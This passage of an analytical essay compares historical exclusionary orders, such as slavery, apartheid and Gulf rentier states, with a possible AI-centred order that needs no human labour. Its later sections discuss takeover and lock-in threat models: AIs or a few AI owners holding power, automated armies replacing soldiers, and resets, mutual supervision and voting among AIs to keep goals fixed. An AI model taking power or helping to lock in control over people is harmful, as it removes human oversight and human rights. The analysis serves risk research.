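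Something else, such as local poverty, might have caused both the riots and the Whig gains. But places with more riots had not been unusually favourable to the Whigs in 1830. The riots started around Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so constituencies a long journey from Sevenoaks had fewer riots for reasons that probably had little to do with their politics. Using only the differences in the number of riots that this travel time explains, Aidt and Franck found that each riot raised the Whig share by 2.53 points.

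That second estimate is suspiciously large. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, so the riots would account for a rise of about 24 points, when the actual rise was under 14. This implies that the Whigs would have lost heavily without the riots. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the two estimates to the statistical method, which ignored differences in how constituencies responded, and concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing reform. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, but it is also more vulnerable to bias from a hidden common cause.

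The countryside riots seem to have mattered less inside Parliament. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the vote of March 1831, when the reform bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. They found that violence in towns had some influence on members, but they detected no influence from rural violence. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than fear of revolution. But because the bill passed by one vote, even a small influence could have decided the result.

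The rioters themselves gained nothing from the Act, which gave the vote mainly to owners and tenants of fairly valuable property and raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. Courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported about 500 to Australia. If fear did influence the voters, it led them to share power with the middle class, who might otherwise have joined the poor in a revolution.

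Evidence from other countries gives more support to the idea that the threat of revolution prompted reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that this threat helped to explain suffrage reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of reform in neighbouring countries. A country with a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 8 percent.

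### Armies and navies

The helots of Messenia rebelled in the 460s BC and held out for years, but Sparta kept control of the region. The helots' descendants became free only after Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC. The Theban general Epaminondas then invaded and founded the city of Messene for them in 369. The Thebans, who also owned slaves, freed the Messenians to weaken a rival.

Exclusion had made Sparta easier to defeat. Aristotle thought the city fell because it had too few men. Xenophon reports that only about 700 Spartan citizens fought at Leuctra and about 400 of them died. Because poorer men kept losing their full rights, Sparta could hardly replace the dead. When the Thebans invaded, the Spartans offered freedom to helots who would fight for them. More than 6,000 volunteered, which frightened the Spartans almost as much as the invasion did. Sparta's own rules had caused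 both the shortage of citizens and the fear of helots, but the system survived these problems for generations until it faced a stronger army.

The British campaign against the slave trade was very different, because Britain had itself been a leading slave trader. After banning its own trade in 1807, Britain pressed other countries to sign treaties against the trade and sent warships to enforce those treaties. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. The navy freed about 150,000 people from captured ships. But traders shipped more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any earlier decade except the 1780s.

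Force worked better when Britain used more of it. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized slave ships, and Brazil's slave trade ended within a few years, though slavery itself lasted there until 1888. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in *Asterisk* magazine, Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. Haiti is an obvious exception. If Brown is right about most of the others, their slave systems did not collapse from internal weakness, and the worldwide end of slavery is closer to one event than to dozens of separate ones.

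In the United States, slavery was thriving shortly before it ended. Planters harvested a huge cotton crop in 1860, and the market value of slaves was higher than ever. Abraham Lincoln won that year's election promising to stop slavery from spreading, but not to abolish it where it existed. Eleven slave states seceded anyway, and the war destroyed the system they were trying to protect. If they had stayed, the fifteen slave states could have blocked any constitutional amendment against slavery for decades, because three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment.

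Exclusion caused the American Civil War in the sense that white Americans were fighting over the future of slavery. The slaves also helped decide the result, since hundreds of thousands fled to the Union side and about 180,000 Black men served in its army. But slavery had not made the South too poor to sustain it. The danger to the slaveholders came from other insiders, who resented their power or hated slavery.

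### Soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers

Insiders sometimes open an order because they need something from the people it excludes. Korean slaves did not pay the military tax that free commoners owed, so the state lost revenue as slavery spread. In 1731 the government ruled that children of a slave father and a free mother would be free. Slaves were also running away in growing numbers, and a larger population made it easier for landowners to hire workers instead. By the time the king ended hereditary slavery in 1886, it had been shrinking for more than a century. Of the nine orders, Korean slavery came closest to ending through gradual decline, after more than 800 years.

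Mass armies gave outsiders another kind of leverage. About four in ten British men could not vote in 1914, and many of them soon went to war. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. Denying the vote to men who had been sent to fight seemed indefensible. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform elsewhere in Europe.

But war service did not reliably bring rights. Most of the women who had made shells in British factories were under 30, and they had to wait until 1928 to vote. Around 370,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and those from the South returned to segregation. The Confederacy refused to recruit slaves as soldiers until March 1865, less than a month before its main army surrendered. Its leaders preferred to run short of men because admitting that slaves could be soldiers would have undermined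 their whole case for slavery.

Outsiders' numbers could give them bargaining power even without an army. In 1932 Britain planned to let Dalits elect their own representatives separately from other Hindus. Gandhi thought this would split the Hindu community and began a fast against it. Ambedkar, a Dalit leader, had leverage because Hindu politicians needed Dalits to count as Hindus. He gave up the separate elections in return for about twice as many reserved seats. Black Americans who moved north also gained influence, because they could vote there. From the 1940s onwards, presidents had a reason to care what these voters thought about the South.

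Apartheid is the best example of exclusion that damaged the insiders' own economy. The law reserved many skilled jobs for white people, who were less than a fifth of the population. In the 1970s the government spent about ten times as much on each white pupil as on each Black one. Mines and factories came to need more technicians than they could find. From 1979 the government let Black workers join officially recognised unions, and in the 1980s it ended the remaining job restrictions and the pass laws.

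However, employers needed Black workers' skills but not their votes, and the government tried to train Black workers without letting them vote. In 1984 a new constitution gave people classed as Coloured and Indian their own chambers of parliament but gave the Black majority nothing. This helped to set off an uprising in the townships that the army could contain but not end. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans in 1985, and the United States imposed sanctions in 1986. Economists disagree about how much harm the sanctions did. The banks may have been responding mainly to the uprising, which made lending to South Africa look risky.

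The end of the Cold War then made it less dangerous for white South Africans to give up power. Their government had long presented the African National Congress (ANC), the main Black opposition movement, as a tool of the Soviet Union. In February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened, President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC. The settlement also reduced the risk to white voters by protecting existing property, including their houses.

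The end of apartheid supports the claim that exclusion undermines itself more than most of the other endings do, because exclusion caused both the shortage of skills and the uprising. The timing still depended on events in Moscow and Berlin. The shortage of skills could also force concessions only because employers had no substitute for Black workers, whereas an AI-centred order might be able to replace human workers.

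### Why Britain abolished slavery

If insiders gave up a profitable system because they thought it wrong, weak outsiders whom nobody needs might still gain rights. The usual example is Britain, which abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833.

Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought the moral explanation for abolition gave the British too much credit. *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argues that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. Manufacturers then turned against the Caribbean planters, whose protected sugar trade had become a burden to them. Williams thought the plantations were already in decline by then.

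Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued that Britain's slave colonies were not in economic decline before abolition. Shortly before abolition, British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined. The price of sugar in Britain rose by about half after slavery ended, and Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million, equal to 40 percent of a year's government spending. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also said that profits had fallen in some colonies, such as Barbados, and that historians still argue about how slavery and industry were connected.

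Drescher's figures are strong evidence that slavery was not dying, and Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that nothing else made abolition inevitable either. Many people had long thought slavery wrong and done nothing about it, much as Brown thinks many people now eat meat despite knowing that it is cruel. The American Revolution changed this by making slavery a useful accusation. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for people to show their own virtue or the nation's. A few Quakers and Anglicans used this opportunity to found a national campaign. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson the most important of them because nobody else had the same vision or devoted as much of his life to the campaign.

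Will MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggesting that without this campaign, legal slavery might be widespread today. He points out that forced labour returned in the twentieth century, when Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. This is a weaker claim than MacAskill's, since a movement that failed to appear in the 1780s could have appeared in the 1880s. Brown also claims less than MacAskill, saying that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

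Recent evidence strengthens the case for inevitability. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Places that industrialised sent more. To test whether industry was the cause, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where it would grow, and found the same pattern. Manufacturers were also the largest group of signatories on a surviving Manchester petition from 1806, and they tended to sign early.

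Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition. In 1833, only one member of Parliament with manufacturing interests had links to Caribbean plantations, compared with 30 percent of members who were merchants. Members with industrial interests also talked more about fairness and harm, even in speeches that were not about slavery. Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence for Williams's belief that these members expected to profit from abolition. Instead, industry had brought money and influence to people who already disliked slavery and did not depend on it.

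If industrialisation tends to do this everywhere, some attack on slavery was likely sooner or later. Brown partly agrees. He thinks a movement was unlikely to arise, but that once it existed, its supporters could keep trying until politics turned in their favour. He rejects the idea that slavery would have disappeared because it is poorly suited to modern economies. Slaves worked as servants and, in ancient Rome, as officials, and owners also used them for sex and to display their wealth. The historian David Eltis gives another reason to expect abolition, which is that people who believed in equal rights would find slavery harder and harder to defend. But the United States combined that belief with slavery for almost ninety years.

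The evidence suggests that Britain was fairly likely to abolish slavery by the late nineteenth century, but that abolition everywhere was much less likely. Industry grew quickly in the northern United States too, but the South kept slavery until it lost the Civil War. Most Britons could sign a petition against slavery while losing almost nothing themselves, because the plantations were overseas. Moral criticism seems to work best on insiders who would lose little by acting on it.

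The British campaign against slavery also had help from revolt, compensation and electoral reform. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for crediting moral change with what revolution, war and payments to slaveowners achieved. Revolt and payments both played a part in 1833. The Jamaican revolt had alarmed Parliament, and compensation reassured people who worried about property in general. The Reform Act had also brought in MPs who were much more open to the abolitionists. The Swing riots may have helped to pass that Act, in which case English labourers who won nothing for themselves helped to free slaves in the Caribbean.

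### When one exclusion replaced another

In most British colonies, the law made freed slaves "apprentices", who had to work for their former owners without pay for most of the week until 1838. Planters across the empire then recruited about a million labourers from India, on contracts under which workers could be imprisoned for leaving. Brown told 80,000 Hours that ending slavery later became an "alibi" for colonising Africa. In Haiti, the new rulers forced many former slaves back to plantation work, and the 1805 constitution barred white men from owning land.

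The American South is the most serious case. After the Civil War, Black people won rights that federal troops partly protected until 1877, when the federal government stopped using the army to support Southern state governments. That left white Southerners free to take away Black people's vote, first by violence and later by law. The amendment that abolished slavery still allowed forced labour as punishment for crime, so states could arrest Black men for offences such as vagrancy and rent them out to mines and plantations.

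Former outsiders kept their rights more reliably when they had the means to defend them. The Messenians built some of the strongest city walls in Greece and stayed independent of Sparta. Being a majority was not enough on its own. Black people were a majority in Mississippi in 1890 and still lost the vote, because white people controlled the courts and the militia and nobody outside the state intervened. In South Africa after 1994, by contrast, the new voters elected the government that commanded the army and the police.

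## Whether an order that needs no human labour would still include people

Korean landowners, Spartan citizens and American planters all needed the work of the people they excluded, which gave those people some leverage. An AI-centred order might not need human work. In that case, all humans would lose this leverage if AIs held power, and everyone without a stake in AI would lose it if a few owners of AIs did. The order would still depend on any AIs it excluded, because they would do nearly all the work.

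Human labour still matters a great deal. AI can already do many programming and office tasks, but it has not replaced most human work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (November 2026), a study of the European Union's economy, still treats the automation of a wide set of tasks as a near-future development.

### From lost wages to lost political weight

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that automation could remove the conditions that allowed democracy to spread. Garfinkel started from Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites share power when refusing would be worse for them. Industry made sharing power safer for elites, because a factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Owners also gained from tax-funded schools because they needed educated workers. Refusing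 to share power became riskier, since workers had crowded into cities and could strike or resist conscription.

Full automation would reverse both changes. Machines could put down protests, and strikes would no longer disrupt production. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for redistribution, and owners would no longer get better workers in return for funding it. Garfinkel saw about a 4-in-5 chance that, if people and states still existed in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies than today. A commenter objected that Garfinkel had named social trends that reversed after a few centuries without counting those that lasted, and suggested staying closer to even odds. That is a fair criticism of the estimate, but the economic argument does not depend on the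 estimate.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. AI that does all the work would weaken both reasons. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens' work. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

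Suppose a state spends 100 to educate a child, who later pays 150 more in tax as a result, so the state gains 50. If AI cuts the extra tax to 20, the state loses 80. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school, but one that answered to parents would keep it open. The argument therefore depends on whether voters can keep control of a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

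*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that voting alone would keep people included. People also influence a state because it needs them to run offices, collect taxes and serve as soldiers, who might refuse an order. In the paper's account, companies replace workers because their rivals do, which leaves workers with less to spend. AI companies use their growing wealth to oppose laws that would protect human jobs. Governments automate their armies to keep up with other countries, and politicians ask AIs what the law means and how to change it. Elections continue but decide less and less. None of this requires an AI to rebel or anyone to plan the outcome.

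Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. David Duvenaud, a co-author, summed up the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

If wages disappear, taxes on wages disappear too, but it is much less certain that a state that gains nothing from its citizens will take away their rights. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracy arose and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, giving more weight to growing equality, mass armies and the need for educated workers. Automation threatens all of these, so the conclusion resembles Garfinkel's. But von Knebel also mentions a prediction that cheap autonomous weapons will spread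 beyond governments, which could give outsiders a new way to make themselves dangerous.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about AI agents, replies that the remedies are political, since humans will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax AIs heavily, since an AI may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxes rise. This answers the claim that governments would run out of money, but not the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to go on voting and doubt that their votes will have much effect.

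*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting unrest could disrupt the investment that AI development needs. That might slow the process, but it would not restore people's leverage once AI progress resumed.

The early effects of automation may be mild. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* models Europe's economy, and in its baseline case automation raises both output and wages but reduces workers' share of income, which erodes the tax base. If governments keep public services at their present level, the services cost a smaller share of a growing economy, which offsets some of the loss. But the model describes an economy in which human work still has value, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen if that value disappeared.

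The programmes that displaced workers need may be the first to lose funding. Employers pay payroll tax on people but not on AIs, so they cut their tax bill by replacing staff. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this tax generally pays for programmes such as retirement and healthcare. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce a tax on AI use before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

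### Scarce labour and bondage

The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that serfdom and slavery tend to arise where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. A peasant who can farm empty land will not accept less from a landowner than that land would yield, so the landowner can profit only by stopping the peasant from leaving. Domar argued that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three.

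The table uses made-up numbers to extend this reasoning to an economy with cheap AI. A worker needs 40 a year to stay alive, and an owner who holds someone in bondage has to provide that amount.

| Situation | What one more worker produces, and a free worker's wage | Owner's gain from bondage |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful land | 100 | 60 |
| Crowded land | 45 | 5 |
| AIs do the same work for 10 | 10 | −30 |

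On crowded land, free workers are poor, and the gain from enslaving them may not cover the cost of guards, so owners have little reason to keep them in bondage. With cheap AI, owners would lose money by enslaving anyone, and a free worker could not survive on the wage. Domar's hypothesis therefore suggests that an AI-centred order would be unlikely to enslave humans for their labour, but it gives no reason to think that the order would support them.

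Historians have disputed the hypothesis for decades. Labour became scarce in western Europe after the mid-fourteenth-century Black Death, but serfdom declined. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises one explanation, from Michael Postan and from Douglass North and Robert Thomas, that peasants could leave for vacant farms or jobs in towns. Robert Brenner rejected the idea that the supply of land and labour explains serfdom, and stressed the balance of power between lords and peasants. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied more than 11,000 villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia and found that lords did demand more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to workers. Labour scarcity seems to give landowners a motive for coercion, but their ability to act on it depends on politics.

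The hypothesis has a different implication if the outsiders are AIs. If anyone could copy an AI cheaply, competition would push a free AI's wage down towards the cost of running it. Owning an AI would then be only slightly more profitable than hiring one, so humans would lose little by freeing AIs. But a company that had paid to train an AI would still want to recover its costs.

### States that live on oil

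The Gulf monarchies come closest to being states that can afford to support their citizens without needing their work. They also rely on migrants who almost never become citizens. The table shows approximate shares for 2024. Most of the figures come from governments, but those for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are outside estimates because neither state regularly publishes the split.

| Country | Residents who are not citizens |
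|---|---|
| Qatar | 88% |
| United Arab Emirates | 88% |
| Kuwait | 69% |
| Bahrain | 53% |
| Saudi Arabia | 44% |
| Oman | 43% |

Citizens of the Gulf states typically receive free schooling and healthcare, and many have government jobs that produce little. Migrants build the cities and staff the shops, and their employers have often controlled whether they could change jobs, although several governments have loosened these rules. Being useful is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inclusion, since these states exclude migrants they could not do without while including many citizens whose labour they hardly need.

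*Position* is wrong to state that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote a much more accurate comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

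Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the sultan's fear of rebellion. He faced a left-wing uprising when oil money began to arrive, and he used welfare to win people over. They found a similar pattern in other oil-rich states where rebels threatened to take over the central government. If they are right, the Gulf is less reassuring than it looks, because rulers with automated police might never feel such a threat.

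Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and without a rebellion it built an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with strong democracies did not. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show that institutions were the cause. The objection applies less to Masi and Ricciuti's wider comparison, which gives people in established democracies some reason for hope.

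AI also differs from oil in ways that make it look more dangerous. Gulf rulers still need citizens as officials and soldiers, because oil can't do those jobs, and they share a religion and often family ties with them. Oil will also eventually run out or lose its value, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. AI could replace officials and soldiers as well as workers, and it keeps improving.

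Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that provide for their people, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable kind because they would have popular support. Their citizens would live comfortably but have no control over the government. In Kuwait, one of the Gulf states, the ruler suspended the elected parliament in May 2024. Since that year, the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

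### When settlers wanted the land

Conquerors have often spared people who could pay them. On AXRP, Guive Assadi pointed out that Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. Assadi also described how the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols, who were planning to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, to tax them instead. These cases count against the idea that stronger societies always take everything. But in each case the conquerors needed taxpayers or local rulers, so the cases do not show what happens to people nobody needs.

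The Cherokee had land in the American South that white settlers wanted for cotton and gold. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to help Native Americans adopt modern farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy and took the land. Assadi considers Jackson's decision irrational because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and had more reason to fight.

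Historians describe a smaller difference between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia it would end Native landholding there, and a year later Jefferson wrote privately of letting Native leaders run into debt so that they would sell. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned slaves. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Georgia gave the land away by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced out most of the Cherokee who remained. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died.

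Assadi is right that the policy also harmed the United States. The Seminole in Florida resisted removal in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But despite the broken promises, many other Native nations kept signing treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes the southern planters and northern investors who profited from the expulsions. They gained a great deal, while the federal government paid for the soldiers. White Americans kept buying land, undeterred by the possibility that the government would take theirs next.

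This case is troubling for Assadi's proposal to give AIs and humans a shared system of property, because the Cherokee had adopted so much of American economic life. But they were never full members of the system. Their land rights rested on treaties between separate nations, and Georgia did not let them testify in court against white people. Humans today have a stronger position, since they wrote the laws that AIs would inherit.

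Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the closest match to what people fear from AI. British settlers arrived in 1803, and by the 1830s they had killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal people on the main island. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of a shared property system or any Tasmanian government that could negotiate. Assadi describes the war as a series of scattered killings by both sides.

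That leaves out much of what the colonial government did. It declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 it sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out. Negotiation was also possible. George Augustus Robinson, the governor's go-between, persuaded most of the survivors to leave, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement. Tasmania is therefore weaker evidence than Assadi suggests for the claim that removal happens only when the two sides cannot bargain.

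In both places the settlers already had other people to do the work. Convicts herded sheep in Tasmania, and enslaved Black people picked cotton in Georgia. But white workers were scarce on the cattle stations of northern Australia, so station owners relied on Aboriginal stockmen. The owners treated them badly and often paid them only in rations, but many of the stockmen stayed on their own country. In 1966 the Gurindji people walked off Wave Hill station, and in 1975 the government handed them back some of their land. The Gurindji had labour to withhold, which people in a fully automated economy would not have.

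### Pensioners and people who live on investments

Roko Mijic and others reply that modern societies already protect people who do no work. Pensioners keep their savings, and rich heirs keep their shares. If people had to be useful to keep their property, they argue, somebody would have taken both by now.

Pensioners have protections that humans under AI rule would lack. Workers expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in how society treats the old. Assadi suggested on the AXRP podcast that AIs might also want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but did not want to rely on this. Filan thought that developers would prefer to build AIs that did not want to stop working.

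Most pensioners also have younger relatives who care about them. When the Nazis began killing disabled people in 1939, protests by families and clergy helped make Hitler halt the main programme in 1941, though doctors continued the killings less openly. If a few thousand humans owned the AIs, their relatives and friends might be safe for the same reason, but the owners could not be close to billions of people.

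Old people also vote. About three-quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Britain introduced its first state pension in 1909, after most working men had gained the vote. If elections stopped mattering, pensioners would lose the protection their votes give them, as would everyone else.

People who live on investments are a better comparison, because they need neither sympathetic relatives nor large numbers. Courts protect an idle shareholder under the same rules as a working one, and singling out the idle might make other owners fear they would be next. But investors can lose their wealth even if no law takes it. In 1923 inflation wiped out German savings held in marks, while people who owned land or factories did much better. An AI-run central bank could do the same to humans if they held mostly cash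 and bonds. The comparison also doesn't apply to people who have no investments.

### Whether plenty would make inclusion cheap

If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, giving every person today's average income would take about 1 percent of output. Carles Boix (2021) argues more generally in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that growth makes rich people more willing to accept taxes, because each extra dollar matters less to them. In established democracies, elections would also give politicians a reason to respond to people who lost out.

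This argument is strongest for payments of a fixed amount, which matter less to people as they grow richer. It is weaker for taxes that take a fixed share of income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, losing half their income hurts a billionaire as much as anyone else. Rich owners might therefore agree to a basic income but still resist giving voters the power to set tax rates.

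Support might also cost more than it would at today's prices. AIs would make many goods cheaper, but they would compete with humans for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. If the things people need to live became 50 times as expensive, the 1 percent could rise to 50 percent. Humans who owned land or power stations would gain from the higher prices, while those who owned nothing would depend on others continuing to give them increasingly expensive support.

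Even when support is cheap, the people who receive it may have no rights. The colonial government sent about 200 of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to a settlement on Flinders Island, where it gave them food, clothing and houses. This cost little compared with the value of the land they had left, but they were not free to go home. Most of them died of disease, and only 47 remained to be moved when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

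## Whether an AI-centred order could last without end

An AI-centred order might feed its outsiders and deny them rights for a long time, but doing so forever is much harder. If an order's hazard rate *h*, its risk of ending per year, is constant, its chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−*hT*). An order with an expected life of 1,000 years has about a 37 percent chance of lasting that long and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

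The nine historical orders in the earlier table lasted a total of 4,837 years, an average of about 537. An order with that expected life would have about a 1 in 120 million chance of lasting 10,000 years. The true chance is probably even lower, because those nine are well known partly for having lasted so long.

Hazard rates need not stay constant, but there is little sign that they fall with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose for about 200 years and then levelled off. According to the website Resilience, an earlier study of 42 empires found that age made no difference to the risk. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. States and reigns are imperfect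 substitutes for exclusionary orders, which often outlive governments, but none of these studies found a hazard rate that approached zero.

The argument that an AI-centred order could last forever therefore depends on whether AI would lower the hazard rate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI would reduce it almost to zero, and a 90 percent chance that it would stay at 1 in 1,000. The chance of the order lasting a million years is then about 10 percent, almost all of it from the possibility that AI lowers the rate.

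### Storing a rule and obeying it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most detailed argument that AI could make an order last for millions of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that such AI could preserve a set of goals without loss, pursue them faithfully and stop anyone from interfering. They mainly argue that this is possible and say little about how likely it is.

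Written rules become harder to apply as the world changes. People can read the Bible, for example, but they cannot ask its authors about moral problems created by new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions long afterwards. If a rule gave rights only to humans, the mind that first interpreted it could decide whether someone with a partly artificial brain counted as human.

Keeping extra copies of data can reduce computer errors to almost nothing. If a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. This requires the copies to fail independently, so the order would keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake could not destroy them all.

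Making AIs pursue the stored goals is harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant order would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. The order would need AIs of only roughly human ability, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban faster rivals. Its rulers might also accept AIs that shared most of their values, since human successors might share even fewer.

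An AI that starts with the right goals might still come to have different ones as it learns. The order could regularly reset its AIs to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise those that had learned more. It could also have several AIs vote on important decisions. If each of nine AIs has an independent 10 percent chance that its goals have changed, the chance that most of them have changed goals is only about 1 in 1,100. But a vote gives no protection against an argument that would persuade every AI of the same design.

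Michael Huemer expects moral reasoning to undermine exclusion over centuries. An AI-centred order could prevent this by keeping its AIs from hearing moral arguments against exclusion, or even by stopping all progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only orders that refused to reflect could lock in very different values.

### What made past regimes unstable

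The table shows four sources of instability that *AGI and Lock-in* identifies, and how AI might remove them.

| Source of instability | Past example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | A single world power would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New policies after Stalin and Mao died | AIs do not age, and better medicine might stop humans ageing |
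| New technology and social change | The printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions might run out, or the order could halt research |
| Internal rebellion | Military coups | AI soldiers and officials would replace people who might change sides |

The order would have to deal with all four hazards to last indefinitely, because their separate risks add up. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of ending the order in any given year, the order's expected life is about 250 years. Removing three of them completely would raise it only to 1,000 years.

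An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age, presumably because other dangers would soon remove most dictators anyway.

Natural disasters could also end an AI-centred order. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying human civilisation or preventing its recovery. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. AIs should have better odds, because the worst asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by blocking sunlight with dust, and AIs could run on nuclear power. The order might therefore survive a disaster that starved the humans it excluded.

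### Succession and free neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the danger of permanent dictatorship in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even though their policies starved millions of people. Their successors relaxed the terror when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, the regimes could have continued the terror, but the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth to it.

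The new leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind them. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to envy or fear. Caplan put the chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 percent. His estimate was 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1 percent if it did not fall. These are guesses, but they show how much Caplan thinks free neighbours matter.

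An exclusionary order might be easier to sustain than the totalitarian regimes Caplan describes. It could let its insiders live freely and grow rich, which would give them less reason to envy foreigners. Caplan notes that ordinary dictatorships, which demand less of people, have been quite durable.

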